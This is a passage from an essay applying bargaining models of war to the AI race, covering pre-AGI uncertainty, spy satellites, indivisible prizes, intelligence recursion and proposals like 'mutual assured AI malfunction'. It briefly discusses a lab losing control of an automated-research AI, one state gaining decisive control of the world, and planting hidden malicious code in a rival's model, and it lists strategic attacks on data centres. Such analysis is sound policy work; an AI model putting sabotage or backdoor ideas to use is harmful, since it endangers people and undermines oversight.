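Much of the debate about AI and war concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same 2025 collection as Brundage that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. States then know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If progress were quick and open enough for rivals to follow, the dangerous period would be shorter. AGI itself might then help leaders predict how the other side would interpret a threat or a blockade.

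Brundage thinks speed is a danger in itself, because companies and governments in a close race cut corners on safety and security and have less time to understand each other. The Cold War rivals spent years developing ideas such as mutual deterrence and holding long military talks, whereas AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene.

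Kreps and Brundage also expected different timelines. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage's forecast is closer, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and hurrying to shorten it would gain little.

In the bargaining model, Kreps's argument requires that faster progress not add much to the uncertainty, because only then is a shorter period safer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that slow progress means ten ambiguous years with a W of 0.15, and that a serious dispute comes up every five years. Each dispute carries a 26% risk of war, so the chance of at least one war is 45%. If faster progress halves the period, there is one dispute and the chance falls to 26%. But if it also raises W to just over 0.2, the chance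 is 45% again, and at a W of 0.3 it is 63%.

Openness would keep W down, and Kreps assumes a moderate amount of it. Governments could see test results and the scale of training, but not the full designs of models. She admits that states face a prisoner's dilemma, because one that opens up while its rival hides may end up at a disadvantage, and a state hoping for a temporary lead may prefer secrecy. She still thinks rivals have reason to open up step by step, since both want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation. The editors of the collection ask whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely even after AGI arrives. Ding's model suggests that it would, at least for the companies furthest ahead. On balance, Kreps makes a good case for openness but a weaker one for speed.

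Some uncertainty may also discourage a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that could race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people, or agree to pause. When both are confident that they can build it, they are more inclined to race. Moderate doubt widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense, because neither is sure that anyone can win. This doubt is about the technology, however, and countries that share it could still be unsure of each other's strength.

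### Can better surveillance and forecasting help?

The history of spy satellites gives some reason for hope. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that American and Soviet satellites ended the early Cold War's lack of intelligence. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, used data from 1950 to 2010 to test whether satellites affected military disputes between states. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they conclude that satellites make surprise attacks harder and appear to have made the world more peaceful. However, countries with spy satellites tend to be rich and powerful, and others may have avoided fighting them for that reason.

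As Russian forces gathered around Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, Gartzke and Early wrote that exposing military preparations had led a growing share of aggressors to scale down or reconsider their plans, but was not always enough to stop them. NATO governments publicly condemned the build-up, but Russia still invaded.

AI can search satellite images and trade records much faster than human analysts, but it can also help states hide weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model how these two uses affect the detection of secret nuclear programmes. They assume that detection starts with a clear lead. Concealment then improves steadily, because commercial demand drives progress in AI, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis has exposed a failure. Over time in the model, analysts become less sure which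 side is ahead. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values and growth rates, so the model can't be used to predict which side will win. But the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, which led to stronger inspection powers, fits the pattern they describe for detection.

The secrets states keep from each other also limit AI forecasting of war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that two sides can build into a settlement anything they can both know before a war, such as the size of their armies. War therefore results from what they don't know, so nobody can reliably predict which crises will end in fighting. He compares this to poker, in which players would stop betting if everyone always held the same cards and knew it. An AI system trained on past wars might identify which pairs of states are likely to have crises, but predicting how a government would act in one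 would require access to that government's secrets.

An AI system with access to both governments' secrets could better judge their relative strength. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might supply information, help monitor arms agreements and be less prone to human errors of judgement. Kreps imagines independently built simulators with shared rules for testing them, so that states would not have to hand over secrets. But each state would still choose what to put into its own simulator, and a state that gains from seeming strong in negotiations would also gain from making its simulator overstate its strength.

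### When learning the truth leads to war

Powell objects that hidden information can't explain every war, because some begin when a state learns what kind of rival it faces. In the 1930s Britain and France were deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims. They made larger and larger concessions, as a state would if it were looking for the smallest offer that would satisfy its rival. In the offer model, war would come because they misjudged and offered too little. But after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more confident that satisfying Hitler would take more than it was willing to give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

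Powell accepts that German uncertainty could explain the events of 1939, since Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia and might have done so again over Poland. He thinks it is much harder for this uncertainty to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940, because by then Britain's willingness to fight was not in much doubt.

Hidden information also has difficulty explaining long wars, because fighting reveals each side's strength and should soon lead to a settlement. According to figures Powell cites, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time each side usually understood the other well. Wars between states last only about fifteen months on average, so hidden information may explain more of them than of civil wars.

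Powell's objection matters for AI because better surveillance might reveal that a rival is about to become much stronger. In the running example, a one-in-three chance that A's research will raise p by 0.3 is just too small to make B attack. If B could find out for certain whether the rise was coming, it would attack in the one case in three where it was, so perfect information would raise the chance of war from zero to one in three. But if B's initial estimate were one in two, it would attack without that information, and having it would halve the chance of war.

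## Prizes that cannot be shared

Two states may fail to agree because the prize cannot be divided, a problem called issue indivisibility, even if they know each other's strength, expect it to stay the same and gain nothing by striking first. In the running example, if the whole prize has to go to one state, the other would rather fight than get nothing, since war is worth 0.45 to it.

### Ways to share one prize

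Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes often prevent a settlement, because one state can usually compensate the other. Suppose A keeps the prize and pays B half of its yearly value for as long as B leaves A in peace. Each then gets half the value, and neither would do better by fighting. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. As late as 1898, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries still went to war.

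The states could also take turns. If each holds the prize for a year at a time and δ is 0.95, the state that goes first gets 51% of the prize's total value and the other gets 49%, so both do better than by fighting. But if each turn lasts four years or more, the state that goes second gets less than 45% and would rather fight.

States could also draw lots for a prize they cannot divide, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts without a war between families. Governments rarely try this. Fearon says that doubtless nobody in 1870 thought of having the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternate, and that the idea would have broken too many conventions to be workable in domestic politics. He also thinks nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was at the Congress of Vienna in 1815. A century later, the public cared more about who held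 the land, though the land itself was no harder to divide.

### The lottery argument

Powell's objection is stronger, because it holds even if the states have no money, no other issue to trade and no way to take turns. Suppose they draw lots for the whole prize, and each state has the same chance of winning as it would in a war. The draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, while war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, so both prefer the draw whatever the odds. In the running example, an even chance of the undamaged prize is worth 0.5 to each state, compared with 0.45 from war. Both states prefer any draw that gives A between a 45% and a 55% chance, so the bargaining range is as wide as before, but measured in chances instead of shares.

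The argument also covers leaders who like to gamble, since a draw offers them the same gamble without the destruction.

The loser of the draw has nothing and could still expect 0.45 from a war, so it has reason to reject the result. An even split of land doesn't have this weakness, because each state holds 0.5 and would expect less from fighting. Powell compares the draw to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both sides the expense of a trial but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway. He therefore counts indivisibility as a commitment problem, which leaves two basic reasons for rational states to fight instead of three.

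### Holy places and hardened claims

Powell assumes that people care about who gets the prize and what a war would destroy, but not about how they settle the matter. Holy places test that assumption. The political scientist Ron Hassner argues in *holy places*, a summary of his research, that unlike other land, sacred sites really cannot be divided. Believers go there to commune with the divine, and they may want to keep out rivals whose rituals they consider sacrilegious. He thinks groups can share only small folk shrines of little religious importance.

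Believers might also see a lottery for such a place as a betrayal. If each side minded this as much as losing a tenth of the prize, the lottery would be worth only 0.4 to each, and both would prefer war even if they trusted each other completely. Powell's reply therefore works less well for prizes that people think are wrong to bargain over.

Hassner's cases are mixed. Talks over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem failed and clashes followed in 2000, and the dispute between Hindus and Muslims at Ayodhya led to the destruction of the mosque there in 1992. But he also describes more successful compromises, in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. He concludes from the Mecca case, a hostage crisis at Islam's holiest site, that governments should work with religious authorities who can interpret the rules. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* presents a more optimistic view of disputes over sacred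 land, based on evolutionary and cognitive research into religion.

The political scientist Stacie Goddard argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that territory becomes indivisible through the way politicians justify their claims to it. In her account, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), politicians choose language that wins support at home or puts pressure on an opponent, usually without wanting a violent conflict. But this language can make it hard for them to compromise later, because once a leader has told supporters that the other side has no legitimate claim, any compromise looks like a surrender of something rightfully theirs.

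The main case in Goddard's (2009) *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* is Ulster, where politicians competed for support over Ireland's right to rule itself. According to Goddard, the conflict that followed lasted for most of a century and killed 3,624 people. Since 1998, though, people have grown more confident that Northern Ireland is moving toward permanent peace. The land did not change, which supports her view that it was never inherently indivisible. But years of fighting may also have taught both sides what they could and couldn't win, so the case doesn't show that a change of language was enough to make the land divisible.

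Goddard and Powell disagree less than they seem to. Goddard explains why negotiators stop considering a division, and Powell shows that a deal better than war exists even then. If Goddard is right, governments that promise their voters victory in a technological race may later find it hard to accept a draw or a joint project, even one that would serve them well.

### Does technology create such prizes?

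*AI takeoff and nuclear war* agrees with Fearon that indivisibility is rarely a major cause of war, and expects this to remain true while AI advances very fast. But it suggests two new disputes that might be indivisible, at least in principle. The first is between states that are trying to build powerful AI and states that vehemently oppose anyone introducing it. The second is between those who think people should be free to make whatever AI systems they like and those who refuse to tolerate systems that could suffer.

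Both disputes leave some room for compromise. States that disagree about powerful AI could agree to limit its abilities, delay it, or ban certain uses. Countries could have different laws about systems that might suffer, as they do about the treatment of animals. These compromises fail if one side finds even one such system anywhere intolerable, because it then cares what happens inside the other's borders. The essay suggests that AI might help negotiators find deals they would otherwise miss, since many issues people call indivisible are only hard to divide.

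Most of what a country would want from being first to build superintelligence can be divided, including the income, the medicines and access to the system. The national standing looks more like the Spanish throne, because only one country can be first. But prestige alone could hardly cause a war between great powers, because it is worth little compared with what the war would destroy. Only one country could be the first to land people on the Moon, and the Soviet Union didn't go to war over it.

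National pride could still contribute to a war, because a deal would have to suit the nation's identity as well as its people's interests. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that many people and institutions value power for its own sake, so a share of the wealth from AI might not satisfy them.

Sole control of a dominant AI system is the most serious of these cases. Two governments could share control by requiring both to approve every important decision, but the one that housed the machines might later shut the other out. They could instead draw lots for the right to build the system, and the loser would have to stop its own programme while the winner continued. This agreement would be hard to enforce because the system would take a long time to build. Until it worked, the loser would still have an even chance of winning a war, and so would have good reason to start one. If the winner received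 the finished system on the day of the draw, the loser might have no chance in a war and therefore no reason to fight.

The claim that AI is a winner-takes-all contest is mostly about the power the winner would gain. If the winner had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead great enough to impose its will on all rivals, nobody could make it keep a promise to share.

### Prizes that make their owner stronger

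Land often brings soldiers, taxes and better defences, so a state that gives some up may face a stronger rival next year. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that the rival may then make further demands. But even far-sighted states avoid war if they can divide the land as finely as they like and each small gain shifts the odds of winning a war only slightly.

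In his model, A demands a share of the territory each year, and B accepts or fights. A's chance of winning depends on how much it held the year before. The table uses his formulas with the earlier values: δ is 0.95, and a war does B as much harm as losing the whole territory for two years. Each state starts with half the territory and an even chance of winning.

| Rise in A's chance of winning from a further 10% of the territory | A's gain in the first year | Where it leads |
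|---|---|---|
| None | 10% of the territory | A keeps 60% and asks for no more |
| 5 percentage points | 1.0% | A's share climbs slowly towards 70% |
| 10 percentage points | 0.5% | A has everything after about 100 years |
| 20 percentage points | 0.3% | A has everything after about 50 years |

The more power the land confers, the harder B resists and the less it gives up in the first year. But B always does better to concede a thin enough slice than to fight, because it avoids the losses of war and keeps the rest of the land for another year. When land adds a lot to a state's power, these slices add up until B has no land left. If A had started with well under half, B would have been the one to grow. When land adds less power, the concessions lead to a stable division.

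So peace in this model can be very bad for the weaker state, and real states often refuse such a peace. Finland and Poland in 1939 and Chechnya in 1994 all fought much larger opponents. Fearon suggests that small states may fight because they want to build a reputation, hope for outside help, or have leaders whose interests differ from their citizens'.

The peaceful result no longer holds if the next piece of land brings a sudden jump in strength, as a mountain pass or a river crossing might. Suppose A holds 40% of the pie and has an even chance of winning a war. A is dissatisfied because war is worth 45% of the pie to it, and B can give it only a strip of land that contains a pass.

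If the pass would raise A's chance of winning to 55%, A could afterwards insist on 0.495 of the pie. B would keep 0.505, more than the 0.45 it could expect from fighting now, so B hands over the pass. If the pass would raise A's chance to 70%, A could insist on 0.63, leaving B only 0.37, so B fights. For very patient states, the dividing line is again the cost threshold, d/(1 − d), or about 11 percentage points here.

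Powell's threshold applies when B, the state making the concession, also makes the offers. If A makes the demands, it will leave B with only what B could get by fighting. After a jump to 55%, that is 0.405, so B would rather fight now. If the states are patient enough, B would rather fight now whatever the size of the jump. The same thing happens in Fearon's model when the land comes only in separate pieces, however small.

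Both results require a dissatisfied state. If A already held 45% or more, B could refuse to give up the pass and A would have no reason to attack. B could also keep the peace by offering A something that didn't add to A's strength, if B had such a thing. Powell gives the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in 1938 as examples of bargaining over sources of military power.

### A strip of land or a mountain pass?

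Some of the resources that produce a lead in AI can be divided into small amounts. A country that makes advanced chips can sell its rival a few thousand more or fewer each year, and no single shipment is likely to change who would win a war. If bargaining over AI were mainly about chips and electricity, Fearon's model would predict a long series of small concessions without a war, perhaps with one side slowly falling behind.

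The capabilities that chips make possible may come in larger steps than the chips themselves. A system that can find most of a rival's missile submarines is of limited use if the survivors can still destroy the attacker's cities, but it becomes enormously useful once it can find them all. Automated research could have a similar effect if a laboratory that crossed some level of ability then improved much faster than one just below it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that a state far enough ahead might take effective control of the world and prevent anyone from retaliating. If such a position exists, rivals could not divide the last steps towards it, just as they could not divide a mountain pass.

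A series of small concessions can be as dangerous as a single large one if it shifts power quickly. The concessions in Fearon's model are small because B can reconsider after each one, before A has gained much strength from it. Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises by two percentage points a month as it uses the chips that B has sold it. Governments that review their agreement every month can respond to each small change, but if they need a year to renegotiate, they face a single jump of 24 points, more than twice the threshold.

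AI also differs from land in that A can improve its algorithms without B's consent, whereas it can gain territory only if B gives it up. B can stop selling chips if it dislikes where the concessions are leading, but it can't withhold discoveries made in A's own laboratories. Fearon's peaceful result is little reassurance for that part of an AI lead, because A's strength grows whatever B decides. The danger of war then depends on the whole expected shift in power and how soon it will come, as in other cases of preventive war.

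A lead in AI seems to be like a strip of land that may contain a strategic pass. One concession could greatly shift the balance of power, but nobody knows which one. If B thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its next concession will raise A's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, the expected rise is only five points, and B will make the concession. B could therefore give up a large advantage without a fight and find out only afterwards.

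A government that is sure it knows which concession would be decisive may fight rather than make it. Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with the suggestion that people don't think in smooth probabilities, and may believe they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely be crushed if they gave up any more. A cabinet convinced that the AI race has a finishing line could reason this way about its rival's next model, and might go to war over it even though the model would have changed the balance of power very little.

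## Whether a rival's advanced AI is a reason to attack

Some writers believe the AI race has a finishing line because they expect AI to take over AI research. A laboratory a few months ahead would then pull further ahead every month, until its government became too strong for anyone to resist. If they are right, AI could shift power faster than any earlier technology, and the losing side would have little time to respond. A government that believed this might want to attack while it still could.

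### How a small lead could grow

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done without people. A laboratory's progress now depends partly on how many good researchers it can hire. If AI systems could do all the research, the laboratory could run a huge number of them at machine speed, and each generation would design a better one. Leading companies are planning for this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that it could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year or even a month.

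Suppose one laboratory is six months behind another. The gap stays at six months while both work at the same pace. If the leader then automates its research and does four years' work in one year, while the follower continues at its old pace, the follower ends that year three and a half years behind, measured at that old pace. If the leader does ten years' work, the gap grows to nine and a half years. The gap would be smaller if the follower could copy the leader's methods or automate its own research soon afterwards.

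For a rival's lead in AI to be a reason to attack, it also has to become a military lead. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage by developing new weapons faster than its rivals could respond to them, and perhaps even by undermining nuclear deterrence.

In the bargaining model, such an advantage would do more than raise the leader's chance of winning. The earlier examples assumed that war would be as destructive after the shift as before it, which is why no shift could cause a war that would destroy half the pie. A state that could disarm its rival cheaply would no longer face that destruction. Let d₁ be the fraction that war would destroy now, d₂ the fraction it would destroy after the shift, and p₂ A's later chance of winning. If both states are very patient, B attacks when

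(1 − p)(1 − d₁) + p₂(1 − d₂) > 1

Suppose states A and B are evenly matched and a war now would destroy half the pie, so B could expect 0.25 a year from fighting. If AI raised A's chance of winning to 0.95 but war remained as destructive, A could later insist on 0.475. B would keep 0.525 and have no reason to fight now. If AI also cut the destruction to a tenth of the pie, A could insist on 0.855 and B would keep only 0.145. That is less than the 0.25 B could expect from fighting now, so B would do better to attack.

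The fear of a decisive strategic advantage is therefore largely a fear that AI will leave one side unable to hurt the other. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could do this to a well-prepared nuclear power, but B's decision depends on what its leaders believe.

### What the pace of progress implies

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year,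 so the models of a country six months behind could manage tasks about a third as long.

Fast progress doesn't by itself produce a growing lead. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling at the same rate in both countries, the follower's AI will always be limited to tasks about a third as long as the leader's. METR's result supports the claim that AI is getting better at the kind of work AI research requires, but it can't show that one country will gain a lead the other can't close.

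Leads in AI have been short so far. oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, observes that open-source models have consistently closed the gap to the best models within months. In early December 2026, the leading open-weight model, whose trained files anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of months today is weak evidence of how large the gap will be once one side has automated its research. That is fair, but it means a government deciding whether to attack would have to rely on a forecast of something nobody has yet seen.

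In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, from the American policy research institute RAND, similarly describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. An army with a powerful new model still has to buy equipment, retrain its officers and work out how to fight differently.

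Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI will probably become superhuman at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decisions are so complex and subject to chance that greater intelligence may not bring proportionate gains, and factories will need time to make whatever AI invents. He expects many small steps, none of which would let one country dominate the rest.

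These views have different implications for Δ, the expected shift in power. In the running example, a shift of 0.3 ruled out peace if it took five years or less. If automated research produced that shift in a year or two, the rising state couldn't make enough concessions in time, but it could if armies took ten years to absorb the technology. The slower pace might also make the total shift smaller, because the other side would have time to catch up. But very patient governments would still worry about a large shift they expected to last, however slowly it came.

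Some military uses of AI need little reorganisation. A government with a model that finds software flaws could use it almost immediately, but might need a decade to rebuild its air force around AI. The evidence that capabilities are advancing rapidly is therefore stronger than the evidence that power will shift as quickly, though cyberattack is the most likely exception.

### Threatening sabotage to stop a race

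Earlier in 2025, Hendrycks had proposed a strategy with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. They expected states to sabotage any rival that sought sole control of superintelligence, and called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

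Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM partly as a prediction, because great powers have the motive and the means for sabotage, and partly as a way to make this danger more manageable. They want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, to begin any sabotage with mild measures, and to let rivals verify activity in their data centres. They also advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that would look like a drastic escalation.

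They describe the motive as a commitment problem. Russia, they write, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They also fear that a state that automated its research might lose control of the resulting system. Even an ally might want to stop such a project, because no promise about how the state meant to use the system would remove that danger.

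Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, objected, among other things, that the threat may not deter anyone, because a state that halts its programme loses as much as one whose programme is destroyed. In the earlier model of a weapons programme, the programme cost A 0.1 of the pie a year and success was worth 0.27, so A would start if B's attack had more than a 37% chance of failing. The threat therefore deters A only if the attack would work at least 63% of the time.

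An AI programme is harder to deter than a bomb programme in one respect, because AI companies earn money from customers. If this income covered the programme's costs, even a small chance of escaping attack would make it worth continuing. But an attack might also destroy computers that serve ordinary businesses. A state that gave up only the dangerous research could keep those computers, so it would lose less by halting that research than by being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise suggest tying threats to especially risky methods, above all automated research, so that a state has a reason to choose safer ones.

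Critics also doubt that anyone could say when an attack was called for. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that the United States could expand its computing capacity and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step would prompt China to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated research as the line, and argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a government that blacks out a country knows it has done something drastic, whereas a laboratory may hand over its research to AI so gradually that its own staff would disagree about when the line was crossed.

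The researcher David Abecassis argues that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are for months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would be unstable. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war over ambiguous evidence. Mazarr adds that the Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government could attack without a doctrine, but MAIM could also make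 an attack easier to order, because it encourages both sides to prepare sabotage and to leave their own projects exposed to it.

### When a lead is worth a war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war more generally and develop a set of variables that affect the pressure to attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND version of their work, which lists four:

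- what kind of power shift leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

They find that the pressure to attack is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect it to do so quickly and to give the first country that has it a lasting lead.

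In the bargaining model, B's incentive to attack depends on how long A's lead lasts. In the running example, the lead would have to last about nine years before B would lose more by waiting than by fighting. This assumes that A doesn't use its temporary strength to make the lead permanent, which is what people who expect a decisive strategic advantage fear.

### Could a strike stop an AI project?

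According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the largest data centres are so big and give off so much heat that states can't easily hide them underground. The work inside them is harder to see, though Delaney expects China to follow American progress fairly well because it has capable spies and American projects have weak security. He thinks China would find it much harder to predict how a new system would change the balance of power. Many influential people in China also seem to doubt that current language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might recognise the threat too late.

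Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity. A government could start with cyberattacks on training runs, or secretly hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and damage grid connections. It could assassinate leading researchers, fire conventional missiles at data centres and power supplies, or use nuclear weapons against them.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets and that neither could hit the other's without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less might be enough, because powerful states could block the fragile supply chains of the best AI hardware for months or years. The two sides are partly describing different attacks. A government would need to hit a great many sites to end AI development in a large country. It might spoil a single training run by exploiting one software flaw, but that would delay the rival less.

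A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics and power grids across a continent. Delaney estimates that a few such explosions could set AI development back by years. But they would also cut off electricity to homes and hospitals, and the victim would be unlikely to treat this as a limited strike.

A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so it can survive an attack on a data centre if its owner keeps copies elsewhere. Most of Iran's enriched uranium seems to have survived two bombing campaigns, and a model is far easier to move than uranium. The attack would also leave the researchers' knowledge intact. The chips are harder to replace, so an attack would do the most lasting damage where computing power was scarce. Delaney notes that the owner might respond by building protected underground data centres or spreading training over many sites.

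Copying also gives the lagging state an alternative to bombing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage cites RAND experts who found that leading AI companies are years away from reliably protecting themselves against sophisticated state hackers. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power. Theft could thus reduce the power shift without destroying anything. It would help China less if China had too few chips to make full use of the stolen model.

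Besides stealing, an intruder could sabotage a model. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes. This could delay an American military advantage even if the data centres kept running, although the United States would find it hard to tell a bare claim from a bluff.

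### What delay is worth

Even a successful strike may only postpone the shift, and it could start a war. Suppose two evenly matched nuclear powers, A and B, expect a full war to destroy half the pie. B now keeps 0.75 of the pie each year. If A's project succeeds, A's chance of winning a war will rise to 0.8 and B will keep 0.60. A full war now would leave B with 0.25 a year. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, B would lose three years' worth of pie over all future years if it accepted the shift, and ten if it fought a full war.

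B would never choose a full war here, but it might risk one by launching a limited strike. The table gives the highest risk of war that B would accept if A's system were about to start working and the strike had no other drawback.

| How long a successful strike delays the shift | If the strike works 60% of the time | If it works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 year | 1.3% | 1.9% |
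| 3 years | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Permanently | 20% | 28% |

A six-month delay is worth almost no risk of war unless B can do something useful with the time, such as catch up or negotiate a joint halt. If B used the time to prevent the shift altogether, the last row would apply. An attacker therefore needs a plan for what happens after the strike.

The answer changes if B expects A to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the earlier example, where A's success would leave B with only 0.145 of the pie, B would rather fight a full war than wait, so it would accept any risk that a strike might start one. Two advisers who agreed about how well a strike would work and how A would respond could still give opposite advice if they disagreed about how AI would change the balance of power.

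Secret attacks could start a war, even if they seem less likely to, because the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a victim would easily recognise a large missile strike but might not know who was behind a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination. This weakens any threat to punish the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who attacked, because a state that expects sabotage may hold back whoever it comes from.

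Better protection reduces the reward for attacking. The RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's work recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient, and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever leads the AI race, without trying to slow it.

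The advice to make AI projects more resilient conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on projects remaining vulnerable. Resilience seems the better policy if a rival is unsure whether to attack, because an attack that is less likely to succeed and would delay the project for less time is harder to justify. But protection takes time to build. A rival that already fears the other side will gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack before the work is finished, because it would not get as good a chance later. Gradually protecting every data centre would alarm a rival less than suddenly moving one secret project underground.

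### Whether leaders expect to be exploited

The bargaining model assumes that a state will use new strength to demand more. Burdette and Demelash's last variable allows for doubt about this. It is whether leaders think that the rival, once stronger, will eventually fight them or make excessive demands. In the running example, suppose A might keep the existing division even after its chance of winning rose by 0.3. A very patient B would then attack only if it thought A was more than 37% likely to demand a new one.

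Delaney expects China to have little trust in American restraint, because the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests. He also sees a reason for hope, since even a state that was certain to win might lose trade, divert resources from economic growth or risk some of its cities by confronting China. He distinguishes this position from one in which the state could get its way with almost no losses. China has less to fear if the victor would still have a lot to lose.

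According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government yet expects AI to bring about its defeat soon. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this could change if leaders came to expect a single profound threshold in AI.

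According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or it could make leaders unwilling to take great risks against a danger whose size and timing were unclear. In the model, a very patient B that doesn't mind risk cares only about the expected shift, so uncertainty alone doesn't affect its decision. But real leaders would have to answer for a war against a project that might have failed anyway.

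Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this research that helping policymakers understand how powerful AI could become, which most people would want, may also make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would also be risky, because a government that discovered the danger late would have less time to negotiate and would be more likely to see force as its only option.

### Attacks by the country in front

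Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Their work suggests that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

A state with a monopoly on AGI has a motive to attack once its rival starts to catch up, because its relative power is then declining. If its chance of winning a war would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, the fall is as large as the rise that first gave it the lead. In the bargaining model, its motive to protect the monopoly is therefore as strong as its rival's earlier motive to prevent it. Other differences could make the leader the more likely attacker. It would know what its AGI could do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to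 rely on forecasts. It might also be able to use its AGI to find the rival's project, disable it and limit the retaliation.

Delaney estimates the odds of a narrower series of events, in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence
- a 60% chance that China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months
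- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down

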